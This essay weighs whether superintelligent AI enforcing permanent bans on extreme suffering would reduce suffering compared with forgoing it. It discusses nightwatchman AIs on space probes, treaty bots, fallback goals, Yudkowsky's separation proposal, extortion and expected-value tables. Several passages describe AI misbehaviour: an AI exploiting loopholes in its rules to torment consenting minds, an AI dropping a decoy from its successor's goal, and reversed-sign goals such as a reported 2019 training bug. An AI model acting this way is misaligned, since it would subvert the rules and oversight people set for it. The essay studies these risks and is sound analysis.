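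Part of this doubt is about what people would try to learn during a pause. Many supporters want time to make sure that humans keep control of AI. Vinding argues that it is unclear whether human control would make vast suffering more or less likely, and cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52% chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. This figure doesn't measure the size of the difference, so control could still matter a lot. But if the estimate is roughly right and developers used a pause to learn only how to make AI obedient, people with suffering-focused views would get little of the information they needed. They would also want to know which minds can suffer, how to prevent threats and cruelty, and what the people in control intended to do.

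## How permanence could protect against suffering

A pause gives only temporary protection, because later generations could still build a cruel superintelligence or settle space without any rules. The main reply to the argument against superintelligence is that permanence could offer better protection. Any technology that can keep a cruel rule in force should also be able to maintain a ban on cruelty. If people made that ban as hard to undo as any other lock-in, its protection would be permanent. The reply has six steps.

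1. Loyal AI could preserve almost any aim for millions of years, including a rule against extreme suffering.
2. A civilisation that spreads widely through space without such a rule will almost certainly contain extreme suffering somewhere.
3. Outsiders will rarely be able to stop that suffering once it has begun, so the protection has to arrive first and then last.
4. Humans cannot enforce a rule in billions of star systems for millions of years, but superintelligent AI could.
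5. The rule would cost most people very little, so enough of them might agree to it.
6. Building superintelligence could therefore lead to less suffering than forgoing it.

Step 1 depends on the same evidence as the fear of permanent tyranny. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the aims that AI could preserve. They add that humane values and institutions may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run.

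The case for step 2 rests mostly on the number of star systems. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that even if each system is very unlikely to go badly wrong, some will, because there are so many and their cultures will slowly drift apart. The slowest probes that Armstrong and Sandberg considered could reach galaxies with about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars in total. If people settled all of those stars, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of coming under a cruel regime, about 30 billion would. For a 99% chance that none did, the risk per star would have to be below about one in 3 × 10²¹.

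Step 3 follows from the distances involved and the advantage defenders would probably have in space. News of an atrocity could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy, and its inhabitants might prefer that others do the fighting.

Step 4 is slightly too strong, since AI of roughly human ability might be enough if nobody had anything smarter. Superintelligence becomes necessary mainly when the people or AIs who want to break the rule also have it.

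The abundance of resources to share supports step 5. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that can gain far more well-being from them than humans can, and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would lose almost nothing under this compromise, and ordinary humans might still get over 90% of what they wanted. A ban on extreme suffering could be a similar compromise, taking little from people who care about art, religion or happiness, unless suffering turned out to be by far the most efficient way of getting work done.

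Step 6 also depends on what humans would do without superintelligence. If they stayed on Earth permanently, the danger in step 2 would never arise, and a permanent protection would have much less to prevent. If they eventually settled other galaxies anyway, they might do so without an enforcer.

### What people might make permanent

The simplest permanent protection would be a ban on torture, but it would miss most of the ways digital minds might suffer if it covered only deliberate cruelty. Bostrom and Shulman propose that people also avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Otherwise a company could design workers that consent to misery, and one unusually compliant mind could then copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass.

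They would also forbid creating minds that suffer for entertainment. A digital actor with a good life could still play someone in pain, as human actors do, as long as the performance did not create a character in the actor's mind who really suffered.

Rules like these would need limits on who may create minds. Most human parents care about their children, but a state or company that produces digital minds in bulk may not care about them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want regulators to stop anyone from making minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of mistreatment or because of their design.

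Enforcement would have to extend to private computers, where an owner could imprison and torture minds without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to the machine. It would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. Anyone could read its source code to check that it worked as promised. But wider use of cryptography might make some crimes easier to hide.

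A permanent protection could also forbid other kinds of lock-in, for example by barring anyone from building an army loyal to one person. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario about governing AI, a commenter suggests a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. People could still hold almost any belief, but they could give up the ability to reconsider it only if they understood what they would lose.

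### Suffering that nobody intends

Prohibiting cruelty would not be enough if competition rewarded it. Sotala and Gloor discuss an example from Bostrom in which most minds are copies of human brains that run on computers and work constantly. Nobody knows whether happy workers would be the most productive. If anxious workers were more productive, their owners would make more of them.

Even a small advantage could be decisive. Suppose that one worker in a thousand is anxious, and that the number of anxious workers grows 2% faster each year than the number of contented ones. Anxious workers would be the majority after about 350 years, even though nobody wanted a miserable population.

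Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this is true only if happiness happens to coincide with productivity. They also cite the writer Scott Alexander's examples of arms races and races to the bottom, in which people must sacrifice some of their values or lose to those who do. In an arms race, for example, nearly everyone would benefit if every country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to go first.

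Sotala and Gloor give a psychological reason to think that undirected change would do more harm than good. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. As evidence on the other side, people living in the slums of Calcutta report more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect. But that research mainly asked people to judge their lives rather than report how often they feel bad.

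A singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could change the incentives for everyone at once. It could cut every army in half, or forbid the use of workers driven by pain everywhere, so that no company would lose business by treating its workers well. Sotala and Gloor think a well-designed superintelligence is the most likely way to get a singleton in the near future, more likely than a world government or worldwide agreement on values.

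A singleton could also prevent forms of cruelty that new technology would make easier. Sotala and Gloor imagine societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, and online war games full of conscious characters. Players today routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game, so the victims in such games could greatly outnumber the players.

This is a strong reason to want some authority over competition, but that authority doesn't always need to cover the whole world. The European Union was able to ban the smallest cages for laying hens because its law bound every farmer in its market. Space settlement is harder to regulate this way, because any group that could leave the authority's territory could escape its rules.

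### Treaties that AI enforces

Rival powers could limit competition without giving up their independence. Suppose two powers each choose between painless workers and slightly more productive workers driven by pain. If both choose painless workers, each scores 10. If both use pain, neither gains an advantage, and each scores 8 because both dislike the suffering. If only one uses pain, it scores 12 and the other scores 6.

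Each power does better by using pain whatever its rival does, so both end up with 8 points. A treaty would bring them back to 10 if both expected it to hold. Cheating gains 2 points, so if an enforcer caught half of all cheating, any penalty above 4 points would outweigh the gain on average.

Bostrom and Shulman use the term "treaty bot" for an AI that enforces such an agreement. Unlike an ordinary contract, it could apply the agreement to cases nobody had foreseen, for example by deciding whether a new kind of program counts as a worker that can suffer. For many purposes, it would need at least human-level intelligence.

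Both powers would have to trust the system. They could build it together and make its workings transparent, but this would fail if one could hide a flaw that the other could not find. The less skilled power could instead design the system and the more skilled one inspect it, which would make a hidden flaw easier to catch, but this would fail if the less skilled power could not build a capable enough system. Each side would also have to verify the other's armed AIs, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

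Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help rivals reach an agreement in the first place, since each side's threats to walk away can make negotiations fail. But AI could make commitments credible and so discourage extortion. That would matter for suffering because one of the worst possible threats is to create minds and torture them.

### Rules for space before anyone settles it

A treaty would protect far more beings if it were agreed before space settlement, while everyone who might break it still lived in one solar system. Early agreements can also last. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Spain and Portugal, which agreed how to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps of the land, only accounts from a single voyage, yet Brazilians still speak Portuguese as a result. The people who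 already lived there took no part in the negotiations, and future digital minds would similarly have no part in negotiating an early treaty.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects that governments may have only a few years between realising that large-scale settlement is close and seeing it begin. He suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and doing so now, while few people would object. He also asks whether people who own distant resources should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that seriously delaying settlement may require more international agreement than is feasible, and recommends agreeing on rules for property and weapons in advance.

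If people waited a century to discuss and agree on good rules, only about one in 50 million reachable galaxies would move out of range, at the rate Ord calculated.

The most detailed recent proposals are in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario includes rules against slavery and torture, and its supplement on space governance gives people claims to resources in space. According to the supplement, advanced AI might have to think hard about exactly what "slavery" and "torture" cover, which depends on questions such as what counts as a negative experience.

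The supplement also suggests, in passing, that every probe might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops settlers from seizing others' resources. Forethought has developed this idea into a broader plan.

1. People agree on a short code of prohibitions before any probe leaves the solar system.
2. Every probe carries a nightwatchman that enforces the code.
3. At the destination, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anyone in the colony, and monitors heavy industry and the creation of new AIs.
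4. It prevents settlers from seizing others' property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering, and otherwise lets them govern themselves.
5. It allows new probes to leave only if they carry a copy of it.
6. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote.

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to be perfectly reliable, because a single colony that found a way could destroy the universe for everyone. Protection against suffering can tolerate more failures. If nightwatchmen failed in one colony in a million, and the colonies were otherwise alike, they would still prevent 99.9999% of the suffering that the settlers would have caused. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the nightwatchmen cause no suffering themselves.

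Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. It acknowledges that people would then be free to create vast suffering. Most future lives may come after that separation, so a nightwatchman meant to prevent suffering would have to stay on.

Some readers of *AI 2040* doubt that a few rules are enough. One commenter on the Alignment Forum calls laws against slavery and torture "nowhere near sufficient" and not particularly well defined. Another asks why an AI wise enough to define torture should not work out all of morality first. A co-author replies that handing such questions to AI is basically the right approach, but that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

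*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their claims to space, because the rich could buy most of them and keep them forever. It compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply. The essay also describes an idea from the supplement to distribute 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. After a thousand years, 70% would still have no owner, and people could improve the rules before distributing the rest.

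### Simpler goals as a safeguard

These plans need AI that does what its makers intend. Sotala and Gloor also consider how to limit the damage if an AI does not. Aligning an AI fully with human values may require getting very many details right, and they think it is much easier to give it goals that merely keep it from causing vast suffering.

Suppose a wonderful future requires an AI to have 20 independent features, each with a 90% chance of turning out right. The chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If avoiding vast suffering requires only two of them, the chance of that is 81%.

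Sotala and Gloor propose giving an AI a goal with several layers. If the top layer fails certain safety criteria, a simpler and less ambitious "fallback goal" takes over. A related safeguard would have the AI buy time while people worked on alignment more carefully. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the fallback would have to take over whenever the top layer failed them, and only then.

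Choosing the reduction of suffering as a fallback goal could backfire. If there were several superintelligences, a rival could create suffering to force concessions from the one that wanted to reduce it.

Sotala and Gloor also describe a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values. An error that reversed the AI's goal would then be less dangerous, because the AI would lack the information to work out what humans consider worse than death. The AI would also be harder to extort.

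These safeguards restrain a single AI. A nightwatchman has the harder job of stopping everyone else from causing suffering, which requires recognising it in kinds of mind that its makers never imagined. Yudkowsky's proposal would make this more difficult, because an AI with little information about what people most fear is less able to prevent it. The claim that avoiding the worst is easier than achieving the best is therefore more convincing for fallback goals than for policing a galaxy.

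### Fixing a few prohibitions and leaving the rest open

A permanent protection against suffering doesn't have to settle what a good life is or how people should govern themselves. The options differ greatly in how much they make permanent.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fill space with one kind of happy experience | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |
| Let a wise AI make all important decisions in every star system | Who decides | What the AI decides |
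| Enforce a few prohibitions | The prohibitions and the enforcer's power | Culture, politics and most moral questions |
| Make every rule expire unless people renew it | Nothing beyond the current term | Everything, including whether to allow torture |

Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and MacAskill reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

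Rules with expiry dates suit questions that nobody can yet answer well, such as how to divide up space or which political rights AIs should have, but they would be weak protection against torture. A ban with a 95% chance of being renewed every 20 years would have about a 60% chance of lasting 200 years and an 8% chance of lasting 1,000. People could make most rules temporary and reserve permanence for the few prohibitions they were surest of.

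Even a short list would need some room for change. If scientists discovered that a simple kind of program could suffer, a ban that did not cover such programs would not protect them. One solution would be to let voters extend a prohibition to new kinds of mind but never narrow it. However, voters could not then correct a mistaken extension, such as one to programs that feel nothing. MacAskill also warns in his Forethought essay on path-dependence that if a world commits itself only to minimal moral norms, those norms might lead to a much more thorough lock-in.

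### What Germany's unamendable clauses secure

Some countries have already tried to protect a few principles from any majority. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had seen parliament give Hitler the power to make laws in March 1933, by the two-thirds majority that the previous constitution required for amendments. No majority could lawfully do that today, and judges and soldiers would have legal grounds for resisting anyone who tried.

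The clause cannot stop people who ignore the law. The 1933 vote took place with Nazi stormtroopers in the building, after many opposition deputies had been arrested. The Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution.

Judges still have to decide what the protected principles mean. In 1970, Germany's constitutional court upheld an amendment that let the state secretly monitor people's communications without court review. Three of the eight judges thought it violated the unamendable principles.

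The clause also does not protect everyone who can suffer. Parliament added animal protection to the Basic Law in 2002, but the ban on amendments does not cover that provision, and factory farming remains legal. An AI that enforced a constitution could resist a coup better than a court can, but better enforcement would not help any beings the founders had left out.

### Preventing digital minds for now

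People could avoid much of this difficulty for a time by not creating digital minds until they know how to treat them well. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, by a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes between preventing such minds, protecting them from mistreatment, and integrating them into society, for example by letting them own property or vote. Prevention is simpler than protection in one respect, because regulators would still need to identify the minds but would not have to work out what is good for them.

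*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours prevention that ends when conditions improve, and lists four kinds of condition that could end it.

- **Lower risk:** the chance of large-scale digital suffering has fallen far enough.
- **Better technology:** developers can reliably monitor a digital mind's welfare, or have built aligned AGI.
- **Better knowledge:** experts largely agree on which systems matter morally and what is good for them.
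- **Readier societies:** institutions exist that can protect digital minds, or voters support another approach.

The conditions should be stricter if the change would be hard to reverse. This is consistent with the argument for delaying the creation of digital minds, since people could learn more and still create them later.

Preventing AI suffering might not require a ban on digital minds. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests taxing AI systems that have more of the features associated with moral status, making developers liable for mistreatment, or requiring a licence before they release such systems. Companies might then choose other designs, particularly if those worked about as well. But they might also hide or remove the signs that a system can suffer without removing its capacity to suffer.

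One reader objects that if digital minds are as likely to have good experiences as bad ones, there is no reason to prevent them, and that if good experiences are more likely, waiting to create them is a waste. People who think that creating happy lives is neutral would not count the delay as a loss.

In a future without superintelligence, people could adopt the same policy to protect against digital suffering. But they would have to keep it in place for as long as they had computers that could run minds capable of suffering.

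If people create digital minds, the same reader suggests that rights to take part in society may last longer than rights to protection alone. A ruling group can withdraw protection when it becomes expensive, but beings with votes and property can resist, although minds designed to be compliant might never try.

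## Whether protection and harm are equally likely to become permanent

The same loyal AI could enforce a ban on torture or carry out a torturer's orders, so permanent protection and permanent cruelty may be about equally feasible. That does not make them equally likely. Either one becomes permanent only if somebody can build loyal AI and the people who control it want that result:

P(lock-in) = P(loyal AI exists) × P(its controllers achieve that aim, if it exists)

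Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone learns to build loyal AI. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that its controllers make a protection permanent and a 0.4% chance that they make extreme cruelty permanent. The overall probabilities are 20% and 0.2%. If loyal AI became certain, both would double, and protection would still be 100 times as likely as cruelty. Evidence that lock-in is feasible therefore doesn't help predict which kind is more likely.

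In this example, most of the remaining probability is on futures with neither kind of lock-in. Those futures could still contain vast suffering that nobody intended.

### Reasons to expect protection

Few people want suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor think people are more likely to shape the future around what they value than around what they hate, since "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly". The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar point as one reason s-risks may be very improbable.

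Many value systems also share the aim of preventing extreme suffering, and those who care most about it don't need a majority. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a minority concerned about digital minds could bargain for their welfare if improving it took few resources. If this minority controlled 5% of all resources, and a ban on extreme suffering would take a thousandth of what everyone else has, the minority would have about fifty times what it needed to compensate them in full. Superintelligence could make such deals easier to find and harder to break.

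A prohibition is also simpler than a utopia because fewer things have to go right. But for a protection to be permanent, powerful people still have to choose it, its definition of suffering has to cover the right minds, and it has to reach every settlement. If AI is loyal and each of these independently has a 75% chance, the chance of all three is only about 42%. Accidental suffering requires only that powerful people or AIs don't care enough to prevent it.

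### How many people want others to suffer

A person who rejects pointless suffering may still want the guilty to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries and analyses the 1,084 who met its inclusion criteria. The survey included the statement that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

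The researchers counted respondents as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with the statement, chose "forever" as the time that the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such a fate. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

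These figures are weak evidence of what people would do. The questions were abstract, the online samples were not representative, and many participants contradicted themselves. The researchers also know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most theologians would consider the idea blasphemous.

Still, the survey suggests that a popular ban on torture could fail because voters might support an exception for punishment. If a regime kept 1% of today's population alive in agony for a million years, those people would suffer for 20 times as many years in total as all humans have lived so far.

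### Whether rulers would be crueller than other people

Public opinion matters less if one person or group takes control. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill worries that absolute rulers would be unusually cruel, because he thinks the "dark tetrad" of personality traits is more common among people who seek such power.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes four traits that tend to occur together. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, and narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. Machiavellianism and narcissism often come with an obsession with power or fame, and may help people gain power.

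Even a rare trait could be fairly common among dictators. Suppose 1% of people are extremely sadistic, and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to become a dictator. About 9% of dictators would then be extremely sadistic.

Historical evidence suggests that some leaders who did great harm were malevolent, though it is hard to interpret. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Hitler reportedly watched a film of his would-be assassins' executions repeatedly. But historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, and call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to long-term risks fairly weak.

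Ideology can have similar effects without a sadistic leader. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatical beliefs were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Most fanatics who gained power did so through violent coups or revolutions, which gentler people are less willing to attempt. But fanatics now control only a small part of the world economy, and their certainty often leads them to overestimate their strength.

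The researchers think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world, but they take seriously a future in which fanatics permanently hold a small share of it. One per cent of the galaxies that the slowest probes could reach would be more than a million, so an agreement covering the other 99% would still leave room for an enormous s-risk.

### Why suffering is hard to define

Founders who wanted to prevent suffering would still have to define it. They could forbid any life that people consider worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a study in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses judged incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, so a rule based on their answers might forbid lives that the people living them want to continue.

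Another approach is to ask the beings themselves, but a company could design workers that approve of any treatment. The answers also depend on the question. Sotala and Gloor report that life satisfaction is associated with material prosperity, whereas positive and negative feelings are associated with meeting needs such as autonomy and respect. A rich but humiliated population might therefore report high life satisfaction despite feeling bad.

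Small errors in a definition can have large effects when someone benefits from them. Suppose inspectors have a test that recognises suffering in 99.9% of possible designs for a digital worker. If workers driven by pain are more productive, companies will search for the designs the test misses and might end up using only those.

### How today's blind spots could become permanent

A definition can also leave out victims its authors never thought to protect. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time. But the constitution they wrote in 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prevented any amendment to that clause until then. If an AI had enforced the founders' view of who had rights, later Americans might have been unable to abolish slavery.

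Wild animals could be victims of a similar oversight today. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that people may feel little responsibility for suffering they did not cause, and that some value undisturbed nature for its own sake. Such people might want to spread wildlife to other planets, which a rule against cruelty would not forbid. Each planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history, so a thousand planets would contain about a thousand times as much.

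Founders could reduce this danger by letting later generations extend the protection to new victims. That would help only if nobody had designed those generations to keep the moral views of the founders' time.

### A rule that works perfectly and still fails

Clear, perfectly enforced rules might still not protect everyone. In one thought experiment, every person has a private world, run by a superintelligent AI that acts on that person's values. Under the rules, the AIs may create a mind only if it enthusiastically consents to existing, and they may never torture the minds they create. One man wishes nobody harm but believes that a good AI must punish heretics. Another man is a heretic, so the first man's AI looks for a permitted way to punish him.

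The AI designs a mind so much like what the heretic might have become in other circumstances that he would regard it as a version of himself. This mind believes it has a duty to exist, so it consents eagerly. It then suffers terribly because of how its own thoughts work, without anyone torturing it. The AI makes many slightly different copies and keeps them running for a long time. The heretic would be horrified, but the AI has obeyed both rules.

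Bostrom and Shulman's proposed rule against creating any mind that is likely to be miserable would close this gap. But humans wrote the rules, and an AI much cleverer than they are could look for another. In this example, enforcement is already perfect and the fault is in the rules, so enforcers as clever as the AI could help only if they were free to go beyond the rules. Everyone's safety would then depend on the enforcers' values.

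Another solution is to give each person a say in what aims any AI may adopt about them. No AI would then have the aim of punishing the heretic. This would do much less to help animals, or minds that did not yet exist when the AIs adopted their aims.

### How threats could turn compassion into a weakness

Extortion is a further problem, because if an AI is known to care about suffering, its rivals can threaten to cause more of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there.

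According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only if the threatener stands to gain much more than it could lose, the target has little to gain by refusing and much to lose, and carrying out the threat would hurt the target far more than the threatener. The last condition is likely to hold whenever the target is an AI that cares deeply about suffering and the threatener is indifferent to it, because the threatener might need only a little computing power to torture digital minds.

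Suppose the AI would lose 1 unit by giving in and considers the threatened torture as bad as losing 1,000. If it compared only expected losses, it would give in whenever it thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that the rival would carry out the threat. The rival could then make another demand.

The AI could instead commit never to give in, which would remove the reason to threaten it. But a rival might not believe the commitment and might torture the minds to make its next threat more credible. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that people tend to believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, which gives fanatics an advantage in this kind of bargaining.

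Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, threats could destroy most of the future's value even if people carried out only a few of them. They are not sure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AIs would have a reason to avoid such conflicts, because they would all be worse off if they failed to compromise. This is only somewhat reassuring, since humans have the same reason to avoid wars and still fight them.

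A singleton would have no rivals on Earth to extort it, but the character of whoever controlled it would matter even more.

### Why an almost human goal may be worse than an alien one

A near miss, meaning a goal close to human values with one serious flaw, could cause far more suffering than an alien goal such as making paperclips. Tomasik discusses two examples on the website Reducing Suffering.

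In one scenario, an AI's goal has its sign reversed, so it tries to cause suffering. In another, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates have severe mental illnesses. These minds would suffer less intensely than the first AI's victims, because the second AI would not be trying to make them suffer.

Reversed signs do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2019 case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it learn to produce as many of them as it could. Human instructions can fail in the same way. In 2016, a worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a hackers' email as "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". A meaningless reply would have done no harm, but after this one the hackers got into the campaign chairman's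 account.

Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why this matters especially for people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future would by default contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while one with a reversed goal would cause nearly the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, the expected harm from giving an AI the goal of opposing suffering exceeds the benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. Error-correcting memory and independent checks by several teams could make reversals much rarer.

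The risk of a near miss would be close to zero if nobody did any alignment research, and zero if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current research is before or after the peak. Tomasik is also unsure that near misses are worse overall than complete failures of alignment. An AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it to make paperclips.

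### Yudkowsky's proposed separation

Yudkowsky's proposal to keep a full description of human values out of an AI addresses both reversed goals and extortion. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he calls an AI a "hyperexistential" risk if its effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be so different from that of any such AI that no simple error could turn one into the other.

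He does not think designers can keep this distance from extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed, so designers have to concentrate on preventing that failure. They may be able to stay well away from outcomes worse than extinction, because far fewer goals lead to them. Most AIs with simple goals would only kill us, and an AI would have to single out particular terrible states to do anything worse.

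One apparent shortcut is to give the AI a decoy. Designers could tell it that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If its goal were then reversed, the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to write the string rather than to torture anyone.

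Yudkowsky expects this to fail. The AI would realise that the event was likely only because its own goal described it, so it would leave the decoy out of its successor's goal. Designers might solve that problem by choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway, but they would have to make sure the AI did not spend all its effort preventing it.

His deeper solution is an AI for limited tasks that avoids affecting the world in ways its operators haven't approved. If it learns from examples, the people labelling them should give death and everything worse than death the same label, so that the AI never learns to tell them apart.

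Readers of the proposal object that an AI that considered death and endless torture equally bad would have no preference if it had to choose between them. They also doubt that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since learning that someone wants to be free of pain requires comparing that state with being in pain.

An enforcer has to prevent suffering that others cause, so it could follow the proposal only by allowing a fixed list of approved kinds of mind. Whoever wrote the list would decide which minds could ever exist, which would lock in much more than a few prohibitions would. Owners could also mistreat the approved minds.

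### What the protection is compared with

Superintelligence with a permanent protection is clearly better than superintelligence without one, provided the protection does not create worse dangers through extortion or near misses. Even a protection with gaps, if it lowered the chance of a permanently cruel future from 1% to 0.1%, would cut the expected suffering from such futures by 90%.

This does not show that anyone should build superintelligence. A human-only future would avoid the danger of a cruel superintelligence, so a protected superintelligence causes less suffering only if the human-only future would itself contain a great deal of suffering, or if somebody is likely to build superintelligence later anyway. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that people can slow the development of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

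The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works. A permanently cruel superintelligent future costs 1,000,000 units of suffering, and a human-only future costs 100. If superintelligence goes well, there is no suffering. With a 0.1% risk of the cruel future, the expected cost of building is

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The loss from forgoing superintelligence is only 100, so forgoing it is the better choice. If the risk from building it is 0.001%, however, the loss from building is 10, and building is better. The two losses are equal at a risk of 0.01%.

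At that break-even point, a good outcome is 9,999 times as likely as a cruel one. So even if protection were far more likely than cruelty to become permanent, someone who counted only suffering could still have reason to forgo superintelligence. In the example with a 20% chance of permanent protection and a 0.2% chance of permanent cruelty, the expected suffering from building superintelligence would be at least 2,000.

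### How an unreliable ban changes the result

This comparison assumes that a ban on superintelligence would hold. If it has a probability *q* of failing, and superintelligence built after that has a probability *r* of leading to the cruel future, forgoing costs

100 + *q* × *r* × 1,000,000

With a 50% chance of failure and a later risk of 0.3%, the total is 100 + 1,500 = 1,600. Building now at a risk of 0.1% is the better choice because its total is 1,000.

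| Risk from building now | Chance the ban fails | Risk if someone builds later | Cost of building now | Cost of forgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | None | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0 | None | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 350 |

The last two rows show that an unreliable ban is not enough to justify building now. If the ban has a 50% chance of failing, the later risk must exceed 0.18%, nearly twice the present risk, for building now to be justified. It might be that high if the people who broke the ban were reckless or cruel, or built superintelligence in secret without any protections. It might be lower if researchers had used the extra time to make AI safer and to learn which minds can suffer.

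The result also depends on how complete the protection is. Suppose that superintelligence usually goes well, but one settlement in 5,000 escapes the protection and becomes as bad as the cruel future. That adds about 200 units to the harm from building superintelligence, and this addition alone is more than the total harm in a secure human-only future. If only one settlement in a million escapes, the added harm is 1 unit.

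The case for building superintelligence is stronger if a human-only future would be worse. If that future contained 2,000 units of suffering, because factory farming kept growing or a tyranny lasted for many thousands of years, building at a risk of 0.1% would be better even if the ban was certain to hold. People who value happy lives would also count the happiness that a good superintelligence might create against the suffering, which could reverse any of these results.

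For someone who counts only suffering, building now is better when

*p* < *F*/*L* + *qr*

where *p* is the risk from building now, *F* is the suffering in a human-only future and *L* is the suffering in the cruel one. In the example, *F*/*L* is one in 10,000. It could be as small as one in 30 million if the alternatives were a million-year tyranny on Earth and suffering across the galaxies. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether *p* is smaller than *qr*. If the risk is 0.1% now and 0.3% later, building now is better only if the ban has more than about a one-in-three chance of failing. Nobody can yet estimate either risk to within a factor of three.
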